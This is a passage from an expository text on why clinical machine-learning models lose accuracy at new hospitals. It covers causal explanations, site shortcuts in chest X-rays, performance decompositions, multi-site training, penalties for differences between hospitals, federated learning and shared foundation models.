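Differences in what staff record are harder to deal with. Lasko and colleagues explain them with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The causes of a disease (C) lead to the disease (Z), which leads to its effects (E). The label (Y) depends on the disease. Doctors cannot see most of this chain directly. They see observations (O): laboratory results, images, drug records, billing codes and notes. Another set of variables (S) represents the decisions about which observations to make and when. The site (T) affects the causes, the observations and the decisions.

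A clinical model estimates the probability of the label given the observations, P(Y|O). The site affects both what appears in O and how common the disease is, so the observations contain clues to the site that help to predict the label. Given enough data, a powerful model will use these clues, and what it has learned about one site will be wrong at another.

If the model had the true causes and effects as inputs, it would estimate P(Y|C,E) instead. In the graph, the site influences the disease only through its causes, so the disease and the label are independent of the site once C and E are known. Lasko and colleagues write this as Z,Y ⫫ T | C,E. The independence holds only if C is complete. When the label is death, the care patients receive is one of the causes, and the pneumonia case shows how easily a developer can leave it out.

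### Missing results that carry information

Doctors order most tests because they suspect something, so having a result is itself evidence about the patient. Statisticians call this informative missingness, or informative presence. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients at a hospital have sepsis, and staff order a blood test for lactate only when they are worried. They test 100 of the 1,000, including 40 of the 50 with sepsis. The risk of sepsis is then 40% for patients with a lactate result, whatever its value, and about 1% for those without one. A model that used only the presence of the result would have an AUROC of 0.87.

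The other hospital tests everyone on arrival. There, the same model gives every patient a risk of 40%, eight times the true average, and its AUROC is 0.5. Neither the patients nor the disease differs between the hospitals.

Some developers respond by discarding information about when and whether staff ordered tests. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, found that this can make a model worse. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the laboratory tests of a patient's first 24 hours, training on weekday admissions and testing on weekend ones, when staff order tests in a different pattern. Models that ignored the pattern of testing predicted less well and transferred less well than one that explicitly modelled the time between tests and which of 21 tests staff had ordered. The change from weekdays to weekends within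 one hospital is small, and the lactate example shows how a larger change could reverse the result. Developers can decide whether a model should use this information, but an analyst looking for the cause of a failure should always check it.

A "shortcut" is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the disease. Lasko and colleagues object to treating shortcuts as cheating, because a training algorithm cannot distinguish the patterns its developers care about from the others. Human experts use the same kind of information. Radiologists, for example, want to know who ordered a scan and why. But unlike a radiologist who changes hospitals, a model with fixed weights cannot learn that the new hospital works differently.

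### Chest X-rays that reveal their hospital

In the best-known demonstration with images, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's network as an external test. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

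Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 in Indiana. When they scored the two sources separately, the AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined AUROC was higher because it also included comparisons between sick patients at one hospital and healthy patients at the other. Since most of the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai, recognising the hospital was enough to get most of those comparisons right. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

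The network did no worse in Indiana than at either original hospital alone, so its score fell from 0.931 mostly because that figure was inflated. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence interval there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues tested whether unequal disease rates cause the problem. Each of their training sets had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on the two original sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the original sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The confidence intervals for Indiana are again wide, but the larger gap between internal and external results is what we would expect if the model relied on a shortcut.

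A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

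Within Mount Sinai, too, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model trained only on one hospital's images can therefore still learn a shortcut, which may stop working when the hospital replaces a scanner.

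External testing does not reveal every shortcut a model uses. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH images of a collapsed lung show a chest tube, which is the treatment. A network that detects tubes could look accurate at any hospital but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need a diagnosis.

Part of the gap in pneumonia rates was an artifact of labelling. Software labelled the X-rays from the radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted as positive reports that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most Mount Sinai images came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The hospitals' data therefore differed in the definition of pneumonia, the mix of patients and the equipment.

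### How much each cause contributes

In 2024, Lasko and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured how much transfer failure comes from experimental sources and how much from inherent ones, but they argued that inherent sources probably drive many failures. Later studies have mostly diagnosed single models, so the overall shares remain unknown.

The closest evidence, from the Tufts group, suggests that both avoidable mistakes and inherent differences between patient populations contribute to the loss. Models at low risk of bias, judged on how their developers had built and tested them, lost a median of 0.9% of their advantage over chance at new sites, compared with 12% for models at high risk. This suggests that avoidable mistakes account for much of the loss. But only 20 models were at low risk, against 529 at high risk, and careful developers may also have tested their models on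 more similar patients. Models also lost more when tested on patients less similar to those used in development, which suggests that inherent differences matter as well.

The division by Gulati and colleagues does not settle the question either. They separate changes in the range of patients, which are inherent, from model error, but model error includes both overfitting and real differences in medical practice. A hospital therefore has no reliable way to know in advance which group of causes to suspect, and has to examine its own case.

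### From symptoms to causes

The table sets out what an analyst might find and what to check next. Several rows can apply at once.

| Finding at the new hospital | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, but risks too high or too low throughout | Outcome more or less common; different definition of the label | Compare outcome rates and label definitions |
| Predictions too extreme (calibration slope well below 1) | Overfitting; inputs less strongly related to the outcome | Test on new patients at the original hospital |
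| AUROC has fallen, but matches the model-based AUROC | Patients more alike in risk | See whether a locally trained model ranks them any better |
| Accuracy collapses in one subgroup | An input recorded differently, or different care, for those patients | Compare their records and treatment at both hospitals |
| A classifier easily tells the two hospitals' patients apart | Different patients, testing habits or equipment | Find which inputs give the hospital away, and whether the model relies on them |
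| Performance returns once an input is corrected | Mismatched code, unit or definition | Check the other inputs from the same source |
| Same loss on new patients at the original hospital | Overfitting; an information leak; change over time | Look for inputs that staff record after the event |
| Accurate predictions, but harmful decisions | Wrong question | Compare the decision with the care the training patients received |

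Analysts should start with the inputs, because input errors are common and easy to fix, and they distort every later check. For each input, they compare the typical value, the range and the share of patients with no value against the development data or its published summary. They then check calibration and ranking separately. A poor calibration intercept, like that of ADNEX, is no reason to discard a model that ranks patients well.

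If the model ranks patients less well at the new hospital, the model-based AUROC shows how much of the loss comes from the different mix of patients. As a complementary check, Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest training a model on the new hospital's data alone. Its performance gives a rough ceiling, which overfitting may make too optimistic. If the borrowed model comes close to that ceiling, the loss arises because the task is harder at this hospital.

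An analyst can check whether the two hospitals' records differ by pooling them, labeling each patient with the hospital, and training a classifier to predict that label from the model's inputs. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-out patients means that the classifier cannot tell the hospitals apart. A value near 1 means that they differ, but the difference may be harmless. In simulations in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), standard tests for differences between datasets flagged a variable that the model did not use and that had no effect on the outcome.

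### Separating a change in patients from a change in outcomes

If the analyst has records from both hospitals, a decomposition can show how much harm a difference does. Singh and colleagues write the change in the average error as

E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

E₀ and E₁ are averages over patients at the original and new hospitals. Z₀ and Z₁ are the model's average errors at each hospital for patients with the same inputs. The first bracket is the effect of covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. The last term is the effect of outcome shift, a change in outcomes for patients with the same inputs.

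Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of patients without heart failure and 30% of patients with it. At the original hospital, 10% of patients have heart failure, so the overall error is 12%. At the new hospital, 40% have it, which by itself would raise the error to 18%. If the actual error is 22%, because the model now misclassifies 40% of patients with heart failure, then 6 of the 10 extra percentage points come from the mix of patients and 4 from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. More training data from heart failure patients at the original hospital might reduce the 6 points. Reducing the other 4 requires outcome data from the new hospital.

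The calculation is reliable only for kinds of patients that both hospitals treat, so *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares errors over the range of inputs the two populations share. The original hospital's records provide no basis for estimating the error for patients unlike anyone in the training data.

More detailed versions of the method identify particular variables that contribute to a drop in performance. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), a readmission model's accuracy fell from 70% among general patients to 53% among patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from covariate shift, and the two diagnoses that contributed most to it were related to drugs or toxic substances and to mental and substance use disorders in remission. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) examined a model that predicted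 deaths in intensive care and did worse in the American South than in the Midwest, where it was trained. Training it on age-balanced data removed 36.6% of the drop, so most of it had other causes.

A model's overall performance can hide a large drop in one subgroup, but a search through many subgroups is likely to find one that looks bad by chance. To guard against this, Singh and colleagues search for the worst-affected subgroup in one part of the data and test it in the other. Before the search, a clinical expert sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in performance that matter. The test can still miss an affected subgroup. In simulations with 8,000 patients from each hospital, it detected an outcome shift confined to one subgroup in only 56% of runs.

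Their main clinical example is a model for predicting unplanned readmission that was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. The method linked both covariate shift and outcome shift to one input, the number of emergency department visits. When one variable explains both shifts, its definition may have changed, and the team found that the two hospitals had extracted the count differently. After they corrected it, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup. That result does not prove that accuracy fully recovered, but the hospital avoided retraining the model to fit a data error.

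A hospital that uses a published model rarely has the original patients' records, so it often cannot run these decompositions. The calibration check, the model-based AUROC and the locally trained comparison need only its own data. For the rest, it has to ask the developers to summarize their input data and to test the model on their own recent patients. It also needs a clinician who knows how both hospitals work, because no statistical test can distinguish whether patients with the same records fare differently because of their treatment or because of something neither hospital recorded.

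## Designing a model to work at many hospitals

Developers can prevent some of these failures before a model leaves its first hospital. They can choose inputs that other hospitals also record, train on several hospitals' patients, or allow for differences in how hospitals work. They can also share the training recipe and let each hospital fit its own model. Each option either lowers accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the data or adds work at the ones that receive the model.

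### Inputs that most hospitals record alike

A model loses accuracy when the receiving hospital lacks one of its inputs. *A deep learning approach for predicting severity of COVID-19 patients* describes a neural network trained on data from three hospital systems. The network's AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.85 to 0.74 on patients from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The researchers blame the drop on white blood cell counts being missing for every Mount Sinai patient, although other differences between the hospitals may have contributed.

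An input that every hospital records can also mean different things at different hospitals. *Prediction across healthcare settings* (Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) discusses models that predict during an emergency visit whether the hospital will admit the patient. At one hospital, an order for a calcium test strongly predicted admission because staff ordered it in a routine set of tests for sicker patients. At another, a recorded height predicted admission because staff rarely measured height except in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder.

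The developer therefore has to check that nearly all the intended hospitals record each candidate input in a form software can read, and that they record it for similar reasons. Age and blood pressure are more likely to meet both conditions than whether a test was ordered. Restricting the inputs this way loses information. One large intensive care study, described below, used 52 inputs, mostly vital signs and laboratory results. It excluded drugs, procedures and existing illnesses, although receiving a drug that supports blood pressure is a clear sign that a patient is very sick.

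Simpler models tend to lose less performance when they move to a new hospital. Bohlen and colleagues trained models at another hospital to predict death and tested them on Boston patients. AUROC fell by 0.065 for logistic regression and by 0.115 for a neural network. In *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, a 2026 comparison on intensive care records, a neural network's performance worsened by 12.8% at hospitals left out of training and a classical forecasting method's by 7.9%, but the network was still more accurate. Developers should compare models by their accuracy at the new hospital, because a model with a small drop may have been less accurate to begin with.

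### Training on several hospitals and testing on another

A model trained on one hospital's patients can't distinguish that hospital's practices from general patterns of disease. Adding hospitals to the training data helps even when the total number of patients stays the same. In the experiments of *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, models trained on several cohorts performed better in new settings than models trained on the same number of patients from a single cohort.

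Developers often have such data and ignore its structure. Wynants and colleagues reviewed 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular risk models and found that 39 took no account in their analysis of which centre each patient came from. A regression can do so by giving each hospital its own intercept:

logit(risk) = a + u_k + b × x.

Here x is the patient's inputs, b is the shared weights, and u_k is the amount by which hospital k's baseline differs from the average. In a simulation, Wynants and colleagues gave u_k a standard deviation of 1 across hospitals. A patient with a 33% risk at an average hospital would then have a 57% risk at a hospital one standard deviation above the average and a 15% risk at a hospital one standard deviation below it. For a hospital outside the training data, u_k is unknown, so the developer has to set it to zero or estimate it from local outcomes.

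To find out how the model will do at a hospital it has never seen, the developer can use leave-one-site-out testing. With K hospitals, the procedure is:

1. Set aside all records from one hospital.
2. Using only the other K − 1 hospitals, select the inputs, fill in missing values, tune the settings and fit the weights. To compare settings, leave out each of these hospitals in turn as well.
3. Run the resulting model on the hospital set aside, and record its AUROC, calibration and net benefit there.
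4. Repeat the first three steps for every hospital.
5. Report each hospital's result, including the worst.
6. Train the final model on all K hospitals.

Step 2 matters because a developer who first selects inputs using data from all the hospitals has already used the test hospital, so the result will look too good. The procedure requires K training runs, and it tests only models similar to the final one, not the final model. The number of hospitals also limits the evidence, since four hospitals give four tests however many patients they have.

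In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, using 311,400 intensive care stays from four sources: single hospitals in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Boston, and a collection of 208 American hospitals treated as one source. AUROC fell by as much as 0.2 when networks trained on one source were tested on another. Networks trained on three sources and tested on the fourth did about as well as the best single-source network, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a hospital usually can't tell in advance which single source would suit it best.

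The pooled networks often predicted risks that were too high at the left-out source, so a hospital would still have to correct the probabilities. A model can also keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still do worse than one trained there. The sepsis network trained on the American collection scored 0.749 on that collection and 0.769 in Boston, but a network trained in Boston reached 0.824 on the same Boston patients.

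The choice of hospitals also matters. Earlier studies that split the American collection by region found little or no loss in performance between regions. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with so many hospitals in the training data, at least one is almost always similar to the hospital being tested. Leave-one-site-out results from such a collection are therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform at a hospital unlike any of its members. A developer who wants the model to work at small rural hospitals needs some of them in the training data.

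### Three emergency departments

Barak-Corren and colleagues compared the main options directly, using 288,962 visits to two children's hospitals, in Boston and Los Angeles, and to South Shore, a general hospital in Massachusetts. The Boston hospital admitted 19% of these patients, the Los Angeles hospital 8% and South Shore 27%. All the models used XGBoost. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Tested at | Trained there | Trained on all three | Another hospital's model, adapted with local data | Another hospital's model, unchanged |
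|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.62–0.64 |
| Los Angeles | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.62–0.85 |
| South Shore | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.65–0.74 |

The unchanged models did badly almost everywhere. The exception was the Boston model, which scored 0.85 in Los Angeles. Both hospitals treat children, but similar patients did not guarantee a good transfer, since the Los Angeles model scored only 0.62 in Boston.

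The adapted models kept the inputs selected at one hospital and used new weights learned at the next. The study calls these models "calibrated", but learning new weights goes beyond recalibration, which cannot change the AUROC. This recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, which suggests that the hospitals differed mainly in what the inputs meant and much less in which inputs were useful.

The pooled model was trained on patients from all three hospitals, so its results do not show how it would do at a fourth. It also did no better than the local models, probably because each hospital had enough data of its own, with at least 76,000 visits. Barak-Corren and colleagues add that local custom shapes staff decisions about admission, and they expect models that read images to need less local adjustment, though the chest X-ray networks that learned to recognise their hospital are a reason to doubt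 this.

### What it costs to drop unstable inputs

A developer with data from several hospitals can look for inputs whose relation to the outcome varies from one hospital to another. One way is to fit the same regression separately at each hospital and compare the weights. An input whose weight varies greatly, or changes sign, is a candidate for removal. The developer can also keep an input only if it improves predictions at hospitals left out of training.

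Lasko and colleagues object that removing any input that carries information the other inputs lack will lower accuracy. If local practice affects nearly everything in the record, as they believe, removing all the unstable inputs could ruin the model.

The lactate example shows the trade-off. Staff at the first hospital test 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 60 of the other 950. Suppose that 60% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others have a fever, at every hospital and regardless of whether they are tested. A model that uses both fever and whether a patient was tested has an AUROC of 0.92 at this hospital. A model that uses only fever has an AUROC of 0.70.

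At the hospital that tests everyone, both models have an AUROC of 0.70, because a test that every patient gets cannot change how a model ranks them. But the two-input model gives a patient with a fever a 67% risk of sepsis when the true risk is 14%, and a patient without a fever a 25% risk when the true risk is 3%. Dropping the test from the model would correct these probabilities but lower the AUROC at the first hospital by 0.22. In this example, a new intercept at the second hospital would correct them without that loss, because both errors multiply the odds by the same factor, about 12.7.

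Adjusting the model's intercept will not correct its ranking of patients if the second hospital orders the test for a different kind of patient. If its surgeons request lactate for every healthy patient before a routine operation, for example, the model will rank those patients too high. Removing an input is therefore safer when its meaning may reverse than when only its frequency changes.

### Modelling how each hospital records its patients

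Lasko and colleagues propose keeping the unstable information but confining it to one part of the model. A process model, trained separately at each hospital, estimates the underlying causes and effects of disease from the local records. A disease model, shared by all hospitals, predicts the outcome from those estimates. In their causal graph, the process model accounts for the site's influence, so the disease model should hold at every hospital.

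A system that used eye scans to decide which patients to refer to a specialist had an error rate of 5.5% on its original type of scanner and 46% on a new type. Its developers had built it with one network to mark the tissue layers in the scan and another to make the referral decision from the marked layers. They retrained only the first network, using images from the new scanner, and the error rate on that scanner fell to 3%.

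This worked because everyone knew what the intermediate quantities were, and experts could label them. Hospital records come with no list of such quantities. Lasko and a colleague inferred 2,000 hidden variables from a large set of records and used them to predict liver transplants ten years ahead. The strongest predictors matched the leading causes of liver cancer in the right order, which suggests that the variables reflect disease, but the study did not test transfer between hospitals. In 2024 Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal. The proposal would require every hospital to train its own process model, and they concede that retraining a whole model locally can be practical and effective.

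Jeanselme and colleagues chose a narrower target, the timing and choice of laboratory tests, which they call clinical presence. Their network reads a patient's first 24 hours of results in order, including which tests are missing and how long ago the last ones were done. It condenses these into a summary and uses that to predict when the next tests will happen, which tests they will be, and how long the patient will survive. The network is trained on all three predictions, so the summary has to represent the habits of the staff as well as the patient's condition.

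A weekday-to-weekend test on 31,692 patients from one Boston hospital measured the gap in discrimination between a model transferred from weekdays and one trained on weekends. Over the whole follow-up, the gap was 0.011 for the new network, 0.016 for a similar network that ignored testing habits, and 0.011 for one that received the same inputs as the new network but did not have to predict them. At 30 days, the new network did better than this last one, with a gap of 0.013 against 0.021. With standard deviations of about 0.01, these differences are too small to establish that predicting the tests adds much to including them as inputs.

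The theoretical argument for the method assumes very small changes in testing habits, and Jeanselme and colleagues say that real settings probably differ by more. The method is still promising for hospitals with similar routines, but it needs to be tested between hospitals.

### Penalising differences between hospitals

Plain pooled training minimises the average error over all patients, whichever hospital they come from. Researchers have proposed many alternatives that push the model towards patterns that hold at every hospital. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes several, including variance risk extrapolation (VREx), which adds a penalty when the model's error varies between hospitals. With R_k as the average error at hospital k, its objective amounts to minimising

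mean(R₁, …, R_K) + β × variance(R₁, …, R_K),

where the developer chooses β. Suppose model A has errors of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.35 at three equally large hospitals, and model B has an error of 0.27 at each. Pooled training prefers A, whose average is 0.25. The variance of A's errors is 0.005, so VREx prefers B once β exceeds 4. Another method, GroupDRO, concentrates on the hospital with the largest error and would also choose B. A third, CORAL, penalises differences between hospitals in the patterns of activity inside a neural network.

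Rockenschaub and colleagues compared five such methods with pooled training, testing each model on the data source left out of its training. No method consistently outperformed pooled training across the three outcomes. The AUROC results for acute kidney injury show how unpredictable the methods were.

| Source left out | Pooled | CORAL | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.802 | 0.856 |
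| Switzerland | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| US, 208 hospitals | 0.804 | 0.723 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| Boston | 0.835 | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.833 |

VREx produced the study's largest improvement, in Switzerland, but made predictions much worse at the other three sources. GroupDRO was the only method never significantly worse than pooling, but it was significantly better in only 2 of 12 comparisons.

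One likely reason is that hospitals differ in how hard their patients' outcomes are to predict. A hospital whose patients all have similar risks will show more error than others even with a perfect model. A method that tries to equalise the errors can succeed only by making predictions worse at the other hospitals.

Anchor regression penalises something more specific, the average amount by which predictions are too high or too low at each hospital. The largest test of it is by Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. When the hospital is the grouping variable, the method minimises

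Σ_k [ Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² + (γ − 1) × n_k × m_k² ].

The first term is the ordinary squared error over the patients i of hospital k. The second is a penalty, where n_k is the number of patients at that hospital and m_k is their average error, with underestimates positive and overestimates negative. With γ = 1 the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalizes systematic error at any one hospital more heavily. The idea is that a real effect, such as a drug raising blood pressure, should be stable across hospitals, while the link between the drug and death depends on which patients each hospital gives it to. A model that relies on such links will tend to predict too high or too low on average at some hospitals.

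Londschien and colleagues used data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases. They built models on six and kept three unusual ones only for testing: a Chicago network with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital whose data cover only patients with suspected infection. One task was predicting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. In a decision-tree version of the method, the penalty reduced the squared error by about 1% at four of the nine databases and about 3% at the children's hospital.

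To put such percentages in practical terms, the team calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. The penalty roughly doubled that number at several databases, so a 1% gain can save a hospital a good deal of data collection. At the children's hospital, however, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the imported model, even when it was trained with the penalty.

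The developer must also choose γ without seeing the new hospital. Leave-one-site-out testing on the six main databases usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which suited hospitals like those six but was too small for the three unusual ones. Part of the gain therefore depended on choosing γ after seeing results from the new hospital. Pooled training remains the sensible default, and a developer should adopt a penalty only if it helps at most of the left-out hospitals.

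### Federated learning

Pooling requires hospitals to send patient records to a common database, which privacy rules or their own policies may forbid. Federated learning trains one model while the records stay where they are. A coordinating server sends the current weights to every hospital, each hospital trains the model further on its own patients, and the server averages the results:

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k.

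Here w_k is the set of weights returned by hospital k, n_k is its number of patients, and n is the total across hospitals. The server sends the average back to the hospitals and the cycle repeats, often many times. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced this averaging method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017).

Suppose three hospitals have 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 patients, and after one round they return values of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20 for the same weight. The new value is

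0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.53.

This is close to the largest hospital's own value and more than twice the smallest's. If every hospital takes one small training step on all its records between averages, the result is exactly the same as one step of pooled training. Hospitals usually take many steps between averages to reduce communication, so each hospital's weights drift towards what suits its own patients. When the hospitals differ a lot, the averaged model may not work well at any of them.

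The best-known clinical test of the approach is EXAM, which Dayan, Roth and colleagues describe in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (2021). Twenty institutions trained a network to predict a patient's need for oxygen from chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results. Its average AUROC was above 0.92 for predictions 24 and 72 hours ahead. Compared with models that each institution trained alone, average AUROC was 16% higher, and the team's measure of how well a model worked at other sites was 38% higher. These comparisons show the benefit of training on more patients, but not whether averaging the sites' models performs worse than training on pooled records.

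Barak-Corren and colleagues decided against federated learning for their three emergency departments because it adds little when there are few sites, few variables and many patients at each site. They also note that it requires skilled staff and more computing at every hospital, and makes it harder to learn anything clinical from the data because nobody can see it all together. Hospitals still have to define inputs and labels in the same way, and an error in one hospital's units is harder to find remotely. The model weights a hospital shares can also reveal information about its patients.

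Even with perfect averaging, federated learning would produce a pooled model. It removes an obstacle to collecting varied training data, but a new hospital would still have to test the model and correct its probabilities.

### Sharing the recipe

Hospitals can also share the training recipe and each fit their own model. The emergency department study came close to this by reusing one hospital's list of inputs at another. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, tested the full approach in three German hospitals. Most of the team worked for Dedalus, the company that made the software.

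The software runs the same steps at each hospital. It checks the data, extracts the same kinds of inputs from laboratory results, earlier diagnoses and doctors' notes, assigns labels from the discharge diagnosis codes, then trains and tests a neural network. Only models that meet set criteria go live, department by department. Each hospital obtained its own models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury this way.

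The team recorded the models' predictions in daily use during the first half of 2021. The average AUROC at discharge was 0.942, almost the same as the 0.948 on past records. When they ran each hospital's logged data through the other hospitals' models, the average fell to 0.863. The worst case was the kidney injury model from a heart and diabetes centre, whose AUROC fell by 0.205 on data from a hospital in Stuttgart.

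The results at discharge overstate how useful the models would be in practice, because by then the record covers the whole stay and a warning may be too late to help. At the end of the first day, the average AUROC was 0.831. The comparison between hospitals is still fair, since all the models had the same design and were tested on the same patients. It supports the conclusion that reusing the design at other hospitals worked better than reusing the trained weights. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

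A hospital needs more data and work to train a model from a shared recipe than to use one that is already trained. The three German hospitals had records going back to 2004 or 2009, which a smaller hospital might lack. Three Dutch hospitals use a commercial model to predict readmission to intensive care, and the supplier fits it to each hospital's data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a 2025 paper on that model, reports that local implementation takes a lot of time and money, and that hospitals with little data may struggle to reach the desired performance. It therefore examines a single model for many hospitals.

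A newer approach shares only what developers have learned about designing the network. In *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at four design settings of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. These settings, which include the network's width and number of layers, allow up to 256 combinations. Trying many of them at every hospital takes a lot of computing, because developers normally pretrain each candidate on a large set of records before fitting it to a task.

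The ATHENA system starts with the results of earlier tests of model designs at four hospital sites in Florida. For a new hospital and task, it retrieves the five best designs from the most similar of these sites and a summary of which settings tended to help across all four. Language models use this information to propose designs, and the software tests each one on the new hospital's patient records. To save time, it pretrains one large network per hospital and uses parts of it as the candidate designs. Testing 30 designs on records from a Boston hospital took 59 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 900 minutes if each design had been pretrained separately.

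Li and colleagues tested ATHENA at a fifth Florida site and in Boston, on six tasks such as predicting death, long stays and readmission. With equal computing time, it significantly outperformed all four competing search methods in 9 of the 12 combinations of site and task. This advantage may come mostly from the shared network. The competing methods had to pretrain every candidate separately, so each would have had time to try only two or three designs.

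In a second comparison, all the methods used the same shared network, which isolates the value of the earlier hospitals' experience. ATHENA again ranked first in 9 of 12, but by small margins. For deaths in Boston, it scored 79.8 out of 100 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between PPV and sensitivity, compared with 79.5 for the next best method. Its advantage was clearest when the hospital could run only five trials, where it ranked first in 10 of 12.

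Some design choices, such as wider networks, worked better across hospitals, while the best number of layers depended on the task. Records from related tasks helped about as much as records from the same task. All of the competing methods also produced transformers, so the study does not show whether a hospital would do as well with a regression or XGBoost. The computing times exclude the original trials at the four source sites, so the method saves computing time overall only if enough later projects reuse the results of those trials.

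## Sharing a pretrained foundation model

Hospitals can also share the weights of a foundation model, a large network pretrained without labels. Each hospital then adds its own small model for every outcome it wants to predict. This has worked well where hospitals could continue training the foundation model on their own records. The evidence for using the foundation model unchanged is mixed, because it also learns the practices of the hospitals whose records it was trained on.

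### Predicting the next event

To pretrain such a model, developers turn each patient's record into a sequence of codes in order of time, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a laboratory test and another diagnosis. The network reads the first t codes and gives a probability to every code that could come next. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

L = −Σ_t ln P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t),

where x_t is the code at position t. If the network gave a probability of 0.10 to the code that did come next, that step adds 2.30 to the total. If it gave 0.40, the step adds 0.92. The record supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Some models learn instead to fill in hidden codes or to predict how long it will be until an event occurs.

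To predict the next code well, the network has to track the patient's illnesses and what staff usually do about them. A network pretrained at one hospital therefore learns what that hospital's staff would record next, which depends on both medicine and local custom.

### From a history to a prediction

As the network reads a record, it condenses the history into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patient up to that moment. Several current models use 768 numbers. The hospital keeps the network fixed, computes the vector for each of its past patients at the time when it would want a prediction, and fits a logistic regression to the outcome:

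logit(risk) = a + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₇₆₈r₇₆₈.

Here r₁ to r₇₆₈ are the numbers in the vector. Researchers call this small model a linear probe. For a second outcome, the hospital reuses the network and fits another regression.

A regression with 768 weights would need about 134,000 patients under the same assumptions that gave 3,500 for 20 weights. Linear probes need far fewer because they are fitted with a penalty, λ Σ b², which keeps each weight near zero unless the data strongly support a larger value. The penalty limits overfitting, but the hospital still has to check the predicted probabilities.

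With a shared network, a hospital that wants ten predictions can prepare its data once and fit ten regressions, instead of building ten models that each need their own inputs, data preparation and training set. Before fitting the regressions, it can improve the network by resuming the next-event training on its own records. This step, called continued pretraining, needs many records and some computing power but no labels. Fine-tuning, by contrast, uses labelled examples of one outcome to adjust the network's weights.

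### A Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024), Guo, Fries and colleagues tested a publicly available Stanford model, which some of them had helped develop, on data from two very different hospitals. The model has 141 million parameters and was trained on data from 2.57 million adults and children treated at Stanford's hospitals between 2008 and 2022. The test data covered 37,960 inpatients at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, with a median age of 7, and 44,055 inpatients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with a median age of 56.

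The team first converted both datasets to OMOP, the common data model that the network requires. The network's vocabulary contains only the 65,536 codes most frequent at Stanford, and its software drops all others. As a result, it processed 51% fewer coded events at SickKids, and 31% fewer in Boston, than networks pretrained on those hospitals' own records.

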